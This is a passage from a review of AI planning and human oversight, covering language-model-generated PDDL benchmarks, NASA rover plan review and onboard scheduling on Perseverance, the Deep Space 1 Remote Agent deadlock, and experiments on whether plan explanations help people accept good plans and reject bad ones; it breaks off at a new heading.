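Writing PDDL takes expertise, so people increasingly ask language models to do it. Evaluations need to report separately whether the files parse, whether a planner can solve the task, and whether the task matches the request. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planetarium* that a task unrelated to the request can still have a valid plan. Their benchmark converts the initial state and goal of each generated task into a graph, adds any facts that the goal implies, and checks whether the graph matches that of a correct task. It covers three well-known domains and supplies the domain model, so the language model writes only the objects, initial state and goal.

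*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 60 of these tasks, with up to two rounds of repair.

| Language model | Study | Parses | Solvable | Means what was asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zuo and colleagues | 96% | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, shown one example | Rosa and colleagues | 97% | 83% | 42% |
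| GPT-5.5 | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5, shown one example | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with or without an example | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The strongest models have thus almost closed the gap on this benchmark, whose descriptions are fairly formal. For tasks with numbers or durations, Opus 4.7 matched the reference file in at most 25% of cases, although almost all the tasks it wrote were solvable. That test counts any other correct way of writing the task as a failure, so the true accuracy could be much higher. Translating only the goals is easier, and in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), all six models did so correctly more than 92% of the time. Some still wrote a goal when they should have said that the domain model couldn't express what the user wanted.

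Domain models are harder for a language model to write than problem files because it also has to work out the preconditions and effects. Laule and colleagues gave their system plain descriptions of 106 tasks from four domains, let it write and revise both files, and ran the resulting plans in a separate simulation.

| Language model | Files parse | Planner finds a plan | Plan works in the simulation |
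|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 106 | 104 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31b | 98 | 96 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80 | 77 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35b | 61 | 60 | 11 |

For Qwen, 49 of the 60 plans were valid in its own domain model but failed in the simulation. In a domain where a robot moves rings between pegs, one common error was a missing precondition, which allowed plans to take a ring from underneath another.

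A working plan doesn't prove that the whole domain model is right. GPT-5-mini averaged 54% on Oswald and colleagues' two-way score across eight domains without feedback, and up to 72% with it. Perfect scores rose from 17 to at most 35 of 160 runs. The feedback came from plans and landmarks of the correct model, which someone modelling a new machine would have to supply. Hierarchical models are harder still. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025), 17% of the ordinary PDDL tasks were solvable, but only 0.75% of the hierarchical ones were.

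All the figures for meaning depend on a correct answer to compare with, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that new domains have none. The substitutes are weak:

- *Similar text.* In *Agent2World* (2025), direct generation produced the files most similar to the reference text, but only 45.5% of them were executable.
- *A language model as judge.* The judge that Rosa and colleagues used agreed with a human check in 13 of 24 cases. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report that GPT-5.4 solved 90–100% of the tasks in four planning tests when it wrote PDDL for a planner, and 7–49% when it planned directly. But they relied on a language model to mark the answers, and warn that such judges are brittle.
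- *Repair until a plan exists.* Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, describe a delivery task from which the language model had omitted a road. The planner's failure led to the right correction. If a rockfall had really closed the road, the same procedure could have added a road that doesn't exist. Their benchmark contains only solvable tasks, so it can't show how often this would happen.

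A machine-written draft can still save time if the person correcting it notices the errors. *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models* (2024) found that correcting a draft by hand took minutes, while writing a model from scratch took hours.

### Whether explanations help people notice errors

Supporters of explanation often claim that it helps people find errors in the domain model, and for some errors the argument is good. The causal links of the rover's plan include "ridge sunlit", so an operator who knows when the sun sets can object. Contrastive questions reveal unnecessary preconditions. If the operator asks why the rover doesn't use its lamp and is told that the cable is missing, she can reply that the lamp needs no cable.

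Conditions omitted from the model don't appear in the explanation. If warm-arm lacks its sunlight condition, for example, no link involves the sun. The operator has to notice the absence, and a fluent explanation may make that less likely. The plan itself can reveal more than the explanation, since "warm the arm at the base" looks wrong to anyone who knows how the arm warms up.

The experimental evidence is indirect. Laule and colleagues had a language model review each plan against the original description without seeing the PDDL files. When they removed this reviewer, the number of working plans fell from 95 to 73, and the success rate in the ring domain fell from 93% to 40%. So reading a plan can expose errors in the planning model behind it, but the reader here was a language model, and it saw no explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues list D3WA+, an assistant for people who write planning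 models, among the applications of their work, and Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher argue that a repair is itself an explanation of why a plan failed. Neither is evidence that people find more errors with an explanation than without one. An experiment could test this by planting known errors in a planning model and counting how many of them people correct with and without explanations.

### Monitoring the plan as it runs

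Some errors will survive every check made before approval, so the rover also needs to compare the model's predictions with what it observes. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) sets out the comparison for hierarchical plans, and it works in the same way for simple ones:

1. After each action, compare the observed state with the predicted one.
2. If they differ, step through the remaining actions from the observed state, as a validator would.
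3. If a precondition fails, stop and repair the plan. Otherwise, continue.

When the rover reaches the dark ridge, the observed state lacks "ridge sunlit", so the monitor detects that warm-arm will fail and stops the plan. If the rover instead discovers that its lamp works, the observed state also differs from the expected one, but the rover can continue because all the remaining actions are still applicable.

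It is better to check for sunlight before the first drive, which is possible if the rover can see the ridge from the base or the operators have a table of sunrise and sunset times. Early checks matter most for irreversible actions.

Monitoring preconditions can't detect a condition that is missing from the model. If dust keeps the arm from warming, every listed precondition of warm-arm still holds, so the action goes ahead. The monitor also has to check the action's effect, so that the rover stops before driving to the crater if a thermometer shows that the arm is still cold. This requires a sensor for each important fact, and a faulty sensor can stop a good plan or let a bad one continue. The monitor would still miss the dust on the camera, because the model contains no fact about the camera to check.

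## Reviewing and approving machine-made plans in space missions

Software on board a rover can stop a failing plan, but people on Earth cannot step in quickly. A signal can take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so operators see the result of an instruction long after the rover has acted on it. They therefore do most checking before they send a plan. NASA has used automated planners in this work since 2004, and its engineers have described what made the resulting plans easy or hard to approve.

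### A day's plan on the Mars Exploration Rovers

The rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004. Each needed a new plan every Martian day, which lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* (Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, 2005) describes the planning process, which the team on Earth had 19.5 hours to complete.

1. Engineers and scientists study the previous day's data to find out what state the rover is in and what surrounds it.
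2. Scientists request observations. At this stage they have only a rough idea of the available energy and time, so they deliberately ask for more than the rover can do.
3. A staff member called the Tactical Activity Planner, or TAP, combines these requests with the engineers' own. Using a program called MAPGEN, the TAP builds a detailed schedule that keeps within the rover's resources and obeys the flight rules, which specify how to operate it safely.
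4. The TAP presents the plan at an approval meeting. Scientists and mission specialists criticise it and, if all goes well, accept it, sometimes with minor changes.
5. The team turns the approved activities into sequences of low-level commands.
6. The team validates the sequences, packages them and sends them to the rover.

Software can do much of the checking in steps 3 and 6. At the approval meeting, people also consider whether the plan is the one they want, which no validator can determine. The TAP had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on its validity.

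MAPGEN combined an existing plan editor with a planner from NASA's Ames Research Center. This planner treats the start and end of each activity as variables and connects them with constraints of the form

*l* ≤ *t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ ≤ *u*.

For example, scientists might want two measurements of the atmosphere at least 30 minutes apart. The program can combine all the constraints to calculate, in polynomial time, the earliest and latest time for each activity. When a TAP dragged an activity across the screen, MAPGEN kept it within those limits and moved the other activities as little as possible.

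Some flight rules don't fit this form. For example, the arm must not move while the rover is driving, but either activity can come first. MAPGEN had to pick an order and treat it as one more constraint. A TAP who preferred the other order could use a special move that temporarily lifted these added constraints.

### Why planners rarely used "plan all"

MAPGEN offered three degrees of automation. "Plan all" built a complete plan from all the requests. "Plan selected goals" added a few chosen requests to the existing plan. "Place selected goals" added a single activity as close as possible to a time the TAP had chosen.

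The first function aimed to maximise the number of observations, and its plans came close to the maximum. But the TAPs rarely used it, because its plans tended to have no intuitive structure and a TAP could not explain them at the approval meeting. Early user tests had already shown that people under time pressure found a fully automatic plan too hard to analyse.

A second reason, according to Bresina and colleagues, is that MAPGEN had no information about many of the things that made a plan good. A scientist could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not ask for it to be as close to noon as possible. The model also lacked some of what scientists knew about which cuts would do the least damage. The plan with the most observations was therefore often not the one they would have chosen.

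Most TAPs instead added requests a few at a time with "plan selected goals". Bresina and colleagues write that the result was similar to using "plan all", but the TAP had seen every addition and could adjust the plan along the way. The TAP also had a complete plan ready at almost any moment. TAPs could explain such a plan without a program-generated explanation because they had helped to build it.

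This finding, the best known about approving machine-made plans, is based on observation. Bresina and colleagues don't report how often anyone used "plan all", and they cannot separate the effects of the two reasons. Better explanations might not have led people to use the function if its plans still ignored the scientists' preferences.

Nevertheless, they call the need for better explanations their clearest lesson, especially when the planner could not fit in an activity. MAPGEN could display a minimal set of constraints that could not all hold together. The TAPs found this useful when editing constraints, but only the developers used it when building plans, because a set could contain hundreds of constraints. Each observation expanded into many low-level activities, and a conflict could involve these activities and a long series of ordering choices made by MAPGEN.

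Bresina and colleagues tried shortening the sets. Where only the total duration of an activity mattered, they replaced its parts with that duration. They then merged chains of durations and scientists' constraints, which the TAP should already know. These steps shortened a typical set by a factor of about ten, so a set of several hundred items would still have dozens left. A merged item might be puzzling, so they suggested letting the TAP expand it again. Users also wanted to know what they would have to drop to allow a longer drive. Minimal corrections, the smallest sets of goals to give up, provide that information.

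### Explaining a missing activity on Perseverance

Operators of the Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021, use a ground-based scheduler called Copilot and a companion program, Crosscheck, which explains why Copilot left an activity out. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, described both programs before the landing. They point out that people can usually spot a missing constraint from a misplaced activity, but have no such clue when an activity is absent from the schedule.

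Copilot places activities in the plan in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed. The algorithm is deliberately simple because it was also meant to run on the rover, whose processor is so slow that a single run might take 60 seconds even without reconsidering earlier choices.

If an activity fails, the cause must lie in its own constraints, in limits on the whole plan, or in the activities placed before it. Crosscheck finds the earliest step at which the activity no longer fits by binary search:

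1. Schedule the first half of the activities that come before the failed one, and then try to add the failed one.
2. If it fits, look for the cause in the second half. If it doesn't, look in the first half.
3. Keep halving the range until one step is left.

With 64 activities ahead of the failed one, this takes six or seven runs of the scheduler. Changing an activity that comes after the step found would make no difference, so the operators know which part of the schedule to examine.

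The search assumes that once an activity stops fitting in the schedule, it will not fit again later. An activity that needs the drill to be stowed would appear to fail at the start, because nothing had stowed the drill yet. Crosscheck therefore ignores this requirement until the trial schedule includes every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it. Shared heating may still violate the assumption. If two activities need the same mechanism to be warm, adding the first could let the second fit by sharing its heating, and the search might then miss an earlier failure.

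Next, Crosscheck looks for the constraints that clash. For each type of constraint, it has a list of the times at which the activity would satisfy it. Suppose the toy rover has to photograph the ridge:

| Constraint | Permitted start times |
|---|---|
| the scientists' time window | 10:00 to 12:00 |
| the drive to the ridge comes first | from 10:45 |
| the camera mast is free | until 10:30, or from 13:00 |

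Crosscheck tests each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops at the first group size where it finds a conflict. Here each pair leaves time for the photo. The window and the drive allow 10:45 to 12:00, the window and the mast allow 10:00 to 10:30, and the drive and the mast allow any time from 13:00. No time satisfies all three. The operators can extend the window to 13:00, finish the drive by 10:30 or move whatever is using the mast.

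With *n* types of constraint, the search takes time proportional to *n* · 2ⁿ in the worst case. Crosscheck has only seven types, so it has at most 127 combinations to check. No clash in realistic plans had involved more than three types, which limits the search to 63 combinations. Agrawal and colleagues knew of a faster algorithm but did not need it. The search stops at the first size that produces a clash, so it can miss a separate clash that involves more types. The operators would find that one only after resolving the first and running Crosscheck again.

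These explanations are far shorter than MAPGEN's, partly because the scheduler is simpler. Copilot never moves an earlier activity, so an explanation doesn't have to trace a conflict through the rest of the plan. But Copilot can therefore fail to place an activity that a better scheduler would have found room for. Crosscheck explains only why Copilot failed to place the activity, which doesn't prove that no schedule could include it.

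Some failures have no single cause. If an activity would drain the battery below its minimum charge, everything that has used energy since the last full charge contributes to the shortage. Crosscheck lists the users of energy from largest to smallest. In one example, heating the driving and arm mechanisms accounted for over 90% of the energy listed, which someone looking only at the science activities would have missed. The 2020 version also listed activities from before the battery was last full, although these could not have contributed to the shortage.

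During development, the intended users tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions. According to Agrawal and colleagues, a short note attached to the failed activity was usually enough for users to tell what they needed to change. Terms such as "valid interval" were unfamiliar to people without a background in scheduling, and new users needed training. The paper doesn't report how often the users chose a change that worked.

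### Approving constraints instead of a timetable

At first, Perseverance followed a timetable written on Earth. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains that operators set the times with conservative models. On Curiosity, an earlier rover, activities took an average of 28% less time than predicted. A rover that finishes early under a fixed timetable has to wait, and staying awake uses more energy than its power source supplies.

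On 5 October 2023, a planner on board the Mars 2020 rover took over the scheduling. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the change with three activities.

| Activity | Old instruction | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| remote science | start at 11:54:30 | start between 11:30 and 13:30; expect 53 minutes; heat the mast and camera first |
| drive | start at 13:12:34 | start after remote science; heat the driving mechanism first; avoid radio contact with orbiters |
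| imaging after the drive | start at 15:19:50 | start after the drive; do not overlap with remote science |

The rover now works out the times itself. It revises them when it wakes up, when an activity fails, and when one ends much earlier or later than expected. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, report 5 to 55 scheduling runs per Martian day, with an average of about 16.

People on Earth therefore now approve the constraints and a forecast of what the rover will do, rather than the exact timetable. Copilot produces a likely schedule, and a simulator built from the rover's own software modules checks the plan file and simulates the day, including the rescheduling. The forecast depends on predicted temperatures and battery charge, so the real day will differ from it. Afterwards, another program reconstructs the actual schedule from the rover's data. The staff need this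 record because, as Connell and colleagues note, the actual schedule can differ greatly from the one produced on Earth.

Reviewing is harder in one respect, because the constraints permit many schedules and the forecast is only one of them. Suppose the operators allow the toy rover to warm its arm at any time between 10:00 and 14:00, but the ridge is sunlit only until noon. The forecast puts the warming at 11:00, and every check passes. If the drive to the ridge then runs late, the rover may move the warming to 12:30, when it will fail. To find this mistake, a reviewer has to examine the time window as well as the forecast.

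Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, describes a real case in which an imaging activity may run long enough to push the drive after it past its latest permitted start. The operators can prevent this by giving the imaging a cutoff. The planning software also adds some protection automatically. If a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the software inserts a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, which uses some extra energy.

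### A staged introduction

The mission introduced the onboard planner gradually. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, calls the approach "crawl, walk, run".

| Stage | Date | What the planner did |
|---|---|---|
| trials on a full replica of the rover | July and November 2022 | ran realistic plans, including a drive |
| first trials on Mars | May to July 2023 | controlled dummy activities for about 30 minutes; then managed sleep, heating and radio contact; then ran a full day of real activities |
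| dress rehearsal on the replica | August 2023 | ran plans that the operations team had made under realistic conditions |
| first operational stage | from October 2023 | moved activities earlier or later, but kept their order |
| second operational stage | later | reordered activities, extended drives and added optional activities |

In the first operational stage, the software added constraints to every plan, fixing the order of activities and limiting how far they could move. This kept each day close to its forecast while people were learning to rely on the planner. The constraints also prevented some of the savings the planner was meant to provide, so lifting them became the top strategic priority after the switch.

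By February 2025, engineers had run 182 test cases and opened 59 problem reports. Some of this testing came after the switch, because they tested the features of the second operational stage while the first was in use. Small differences in temperature, energy or duration lead to different schedules, so the engineers could not test every possible day and instead tested each capability separately. They also converted real plans from about 500 days of manual scheduling into the new form, and decided that these made the randomised tests they had intended to run unnecessary. Reich and Chien count six more anomalies in the onboard planner that were discovered only in flight.

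Over 150 staff attended training, which had seven sessions and more than ten hours of material. A specialist in the planner's behaviour took part in the daily work for about six months. Scientists who worried about losing control were told that the planner could adjust times, but that they would still decide what each activity contained and when it was allowed to happen. The mission left some of the planner's features switched off because they were not worth the effort of testing and supporting. Connell and colleagues write that agreeing on the new process and earning trust were often harder than developing the software.

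### The record, and how much it proves

By 29 January 2025, the onboard planner had carried out 257 plans covering 429 Martian days, with 7,810 activities and 13 km of driving. Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports over 400 plans, 700 days, 12,000 activities and 20 km by December 2025. Up to early 2025, the mission had gone back to fixed timetables only while the Sun was between Earth and Mars and during a software update.

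Operators can also mark activities as optional, which the rover carries out only if it has time and energy to spare. In an informal analysis of more than 300 days, 96% of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the other activities. One of them, filming dust devils, ran two hours earlier than forecast, at a better time for seeing them. Planning still took an average of 6.5 hours a day, longer than the goal of five.

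Between October 2023 and March 2025, staff filed 159 anomaly reports for the whole mission. Waldram links 25 of them to the new system, which he defines broadly as anything that differed from the old way of working. Six concerned failed activities. The causes among the 25 included inconsistencies between power models and mistakes in the ground model about which activities could run in parallel. In Waldram's breakdown of faults, problems with heating outnumbered flaws in the planner's own software. The heating data came from new scripts whose output people had to review by hand, which led to errors.

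Staff caught far more of these problems on the ground, some with the simulator, than on the rover. None forced the mission to give up the planner. Many were errors in the planner's description of the rover and its surroundings, the kind that a domain model review is meant to find. The power model also regularly predicted a lower battery charge than the rover had, so operators planned less than the rover could have done.

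The record shows that an onboard planner can run a valuable rover for two years without a disaster, but not how much the review process contributed. There was no comparison rover running on fixed timetables in the same terrain, and no comparison team reviewing the same plans without a forecast or without Crosscheck. Waldram counted anomalies only from the switch to the new system onward, so the count can't show whether the switch made them more or less common. Over the same period, the staff gained experience and improved their models, which would probably have saved some energy anyway.

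The people who built or operated these systems also wrote the accounts of them and had reasons to present them favourably, so their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise. Bresina and colleagues, for example, had little to gain by reporting that hardly anyone used their system's most powerful function, or that only developers could read its explanations. Controlled experiments are needed to determine whether explanations improve people's decisions.

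### Drives planned by a language model

Claude, Anthropic's language model, planned the routes that the Perseverance rover drove on 8 and 10 December 2025. Human drivers normally plan a route by marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. NASA reports that the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

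Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model then built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own waypoints and revised them. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which the rover's operators already used, so they could check the route in the same way as one planned by a human driver.

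Before transmission, the engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that modelled over 500,000 variables. The simulation checked that the commands suited the rover's software and predicted the rover's position and any hazards. The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Where the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, ground-level images showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely than Claude had.

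According to Anthropic, Claude had not seen those images. This is hard to reconcile with NASA's statement that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners. If Anthropic is right, the reviewers improved the route because they had better information about the ground, not because they reasoned better from the same information. A simulation can lead to this kind of correction only if its terrain model includes the missing detail.

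The rover's safe arrival is weak evidence that the original route was safe, because the engineers had corrected the waypoints and the rover's own software steers it around obstacles between them. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that Perseverance does most of its driving using this software, while also keeping out of zones that human planners have marked. Nobody drove the uncorrected route for comparison. The engineers estimate that the method will halve route-planning time. Two drives are too few to show how often the model would make a serious mistake.

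### A failure outside the plan

In May 1999, a system called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, an experimental NASA spacecraft. One part made plans on board, a second, the executive, carried them out, and a third diagnosed faults. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) is an account by the team that built and ran the system.

Spacecraft engineers had reviewed records of what the system did in the expected scenarios, and a program had checked those records against the flight rules. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues write in *Remote Agent Experiment* that the spacecraft's staff were least comfortable with the planner. To reassure them, the team ran an identical planner on the ground, which could predict the behaviour of the one on board.

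The first surprise came within hours of the start on 17 May, when a graph of the planner's search looked different from the one in the ground test, although conditions were supposed to be practically identical. The team traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets that differed between the spacecraft and the ground, so the onboard planner had been solving a slightly different task. It still produced a correct plan, but the ground test had not covered that exact task.

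The serious failure came the next morning, when the system did not order the ion engine to stop thrusting as it should have. The spacecraft was working properly and the plan was sound, but the executive was stuck because two of its threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) were each waiting for a signal from the other.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how this kind of error arises:

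1. A thread checks whether anything new has happened and finds nothing.
2. It decides to go to sleep until it receives a signal.
3. Before it falls asleep, another thread sends the signal.
4. The first thread misses the signal, goes to sleep and doesn't wake up.

The remedy is to make the check and the start of the wait a single step that no other thread can interrupt, but the programmers had omitted this protection. The failure required such precise timing that it never occurred on the ground despite thousands of opportunities, including during over 300 hours of whole-system testing.

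The error was in the executive, the program that executes plans, and not in the plan or the model of the spacecraft, so neither a validator nor an approval meeting could have found it by reviewing the plan. Finding it required checking the executive itself. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues used a model checker, which explores every possible order of events, on another part of the executive. They found five errors, one of which had exactly the same form as the error that later stopped the experiment. Preparing the model for the checker took about 12 person-weeks, and it covered only part of the code.

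The team stopped the experiment, found the cause by the afternoon and wrote a correction. Overnight, they prepared a six-hour scenario to complete the remaining objectives. The spacecraft's managers approved the new scenario but refused the correction, because nobody had tested it enough. They judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. The scenario ran on 21 May with the faulty code still in place, and the deadlock did not recur.

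## Testing whether explanations help people

NASA's experience doesn't show whether explanations would have helped staff accept good plans and reject bad ones. Testing this requires an experiment in which researchers know which plans are good and show explanations to only some participants.

### What to measure

| Measure | Example with the toy rover | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| prediction | Where will the rover warm its arm if someone repairs the lamp? | a person can predict a faulty model's plan without noticing the fault |
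| judging a plan | accept or reject a plan that warms the arm in the dark | overall accuracy depends on how many plans are bad |
| doing the task | choose the most valuable goals for 9 units of energy | a good planner may do most of the work |
| time | minutes until the decision | a fast decision may be a careless one |
| ratings | "I understand the plan", "I trust the planner" | people can feel that they understand when they don't |

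Trust ratings are the easiest to collect but the hardest to interpret, because more trust is helpful when the plan is good and dangerous when it is bad. Suppose two groups of operators each judge 100 good and 100 bad rover plans, and only one group sees explanations.

| | Plan only | Plan and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| good plans accepted | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| bad plans accepted | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
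| all plans accepted | 50% | 65% |
| correct judgements | 70% | 65% |
| false trust | 30% | 38% |

The explanations make the operators more willing to accept plans but worse at telling good from bad. The last row uses a measure from Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*:

false trust = wrong outputs accepted / all outputs accepted.

Here it rises from 30/100 to 50/130.

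Overall accuracy can hide the problem when bad plans are rare. If only 100 of 1,000 plans are bad, the operators without explanations judge 630 + 70 = 700 plans correctly, and those with explanations judge 720 + 50 = 770 correctly. Accuracy rises from 70% to 77% because operators with explanations accept 90 more good plans, but they also accept 20 more bad ones (50 instead of 30). The explanations are therefore worth having only if carrying out a bad plan does less than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That might be true if a bad plan wastes an afternoon, but not if it ruins the rover's camera. Evaluators should always report the acceptance of good and bad plans separately.

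### Experiments without faulty plans

Model reconciliation explains a plan by correcting a person's beliefs until the plan makes sense to them. In 2019, Chakraborti and colleagues tested it in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. In their first experiment, people played the robot and explained 12 plans to a teammate by marking changes on the teammate's outdated map. Twelve people could mark as much as they liked, and they mostly marked every difference. Ten others had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly marked a smallest set of corrections that made the plan optimal. These results show how people explain plans, but they don't show which explanations help the listener.

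In the second experiment, 27 people played the robot's commander. They had to decide for each of 12 maps whether the robot's plan was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most of those who asked then answered correctly, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

The experiment had no group without explanations, and the accuracy figures cover only participants who chose to ask for an explanation. All of the plans were workable. After a full list of corrections or a minimally complete explanation, the right answer was always "optimal", so a participant who took any explanation as a sign that the plan was optimal would have answered correctly in those cases.

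The participants' requests for explanations are more informative. Under the scoring rules, an explanation was worth requesting if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 5/70, or about 7 percentage points. Yet about 40% of the time, people did not request one when the plan was suboptimal on their own map, and about a third of the time, they requested one when the plan was optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people could not reliably work out the best route. This supports the objection that model reconciliation assumes too much reasoning ability in the user.

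Fouilhé and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the same conflicts between goals. In their family-afternoon task, each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the most valuable combination they could. One group picked questions from a menu and received template answers, while the other used the conversational interface.

| | Templates | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| people | 65 | 66 |
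| average best score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| people who reached 27 | 9 | 10 |
| average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The conversation group rated its interface as significantly more helpful but scored almost the same. A rough 95% interval for the difference, based on the spread of the scores, runs from −1.2 to 1.8 points, so conversation might still modestly raise or lower scores. One typed question could trigger several computations, so asking fewer questions did not necessarily mean getting less information. In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (*r* = 0.33). The questions may have helped them, or more motivated participants may have asked more questions and tried harder.

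Fouilhé et al. included no group without explanations because Eifler et al. (2022) had already found in an experiment that explaining goal conflicts was more effective than not explaining them. They also left out anyone who never used the explanations. Participants saw which goals each plan achieved but not the plan itself, so the experiment tested how well they chose goals, not whether they could spot a faulty plan.

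*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested explanations of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that choose among prepared ways of reaching their goals according to their current beliefs and preferences. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group received full explanations, which listed all the reasons for an action. A second received contrastive explanations, which gave only the reasons for choosing that action over one alternative. A third received no explanations.

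Among the 104 people analysed, contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (*p* = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (*p* = 0.04). But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people given full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

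When everyone saw both kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations, the full one in two, and neither clearly in the other two. Winikoff suggests that some contrastive explanations used an alternative that readers did not have in mind. One compared turning a pancake with a spatula to tossing it, and so left out that the pancake was ready to turn.

Lower confidence counts against full explanations here only because the systems had acted correctly. If the drone had made a mistake, the same doubts would have been useful. There are also statistical reasons for caution. Winikoff excluded 27 people because their answers to the short and long questions about trust disagreed, which filters people by the outcome under study. Of six comparisons between contrastive and full explanations on confidence in the system's correctness, two had *p* below 0.05, but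 only one was below 0.008, the threshold after a standard correction for six tests.

### Experiments with bad plans

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) provides the strongest evidence that explanations help people. In its study, a robot delivers a package inside a building and has to balance travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and had to decide whether the robot's route was the best by those prices. The robot had planned half of the routes using different priorities.

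A group of 49 people saw the route with its estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness. Another 50 also saw one to three alternative routes, with the amount by which each was better in some respects and worse in others. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95% interval 2.0 to 7.1). This does not mean that people were 3.8 times as likely to be right. Converting the published regression into probabilities for a typical participant and question gives:

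| | Route only | Route and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| best route accepted | 68% | 89% |
| route with the wrong priorities accepted | 56% | 25% |

So people accepted more good plans and fewer bad ones. The regression assumes that the explanations change the odds equally for both kinds of route, and the data showed no significant evidence against this. The explanations probably helped because they let participants check the plan for themselves, by working out the cost of each alternative and comparing it with that of the robot's route.

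Confidence rose too, by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, but people were about as confident when judging bad routes as when judging good ones. The robot's estimates were accurate. If it had underestimated the number of collisions, the explanation would have repeated the error.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked thirty people to judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. The plans from the Fast Downward planner were all correct, while half of those from GPT-4o were wrong. Participants judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 GPT-4o plans correctly without explanations and 1.76 with them (*p* = 0.02). Their trust did not change significantly.

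But the explanations stated whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. Participants could answer correctly just by believing them, yet still gave the wrong answer about 12% of the time. The improvement is therefore evidence that people benefit from something like a validator's report. It doesn't show that explaining what each step is for would help them notice faults. When participants could instead ask GPT-4o to revise a plan, trust rose slightly and accuracy fell slightly, though neither change was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest people may have assumed the revision had fixed the plan.

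Plans can also be persuasive without any explanation. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people worked with language-model agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. They easily misplaced their trust when a plan looked plausible.

None of these experiments planted an error in a domain model, so they do not test whether explanations help people find such errors.

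### Checking formal constraints

Some reviewers, such as the staff behind the Perseverance rover, have to judge constraints that allow many plans. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can do this with constraints written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which times. The 62 participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the constraints would win a simple game of capture the flag.

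Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the sets of constraints were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid constraints but usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. The format they saw (formulas, indented English text or a decision tree) made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Participants overall were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

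*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether active learning, a standard teaching method, would improve performance. Accuracy averaged 65%, with no significant difference between people who had active learning, those who also had feedback, and those who had neither. Both studies concern constraints rather than explanations, but they count against the assumption that people can check a formal description just because it has an exact meaning.

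### What persuades people to accept a language model's answer

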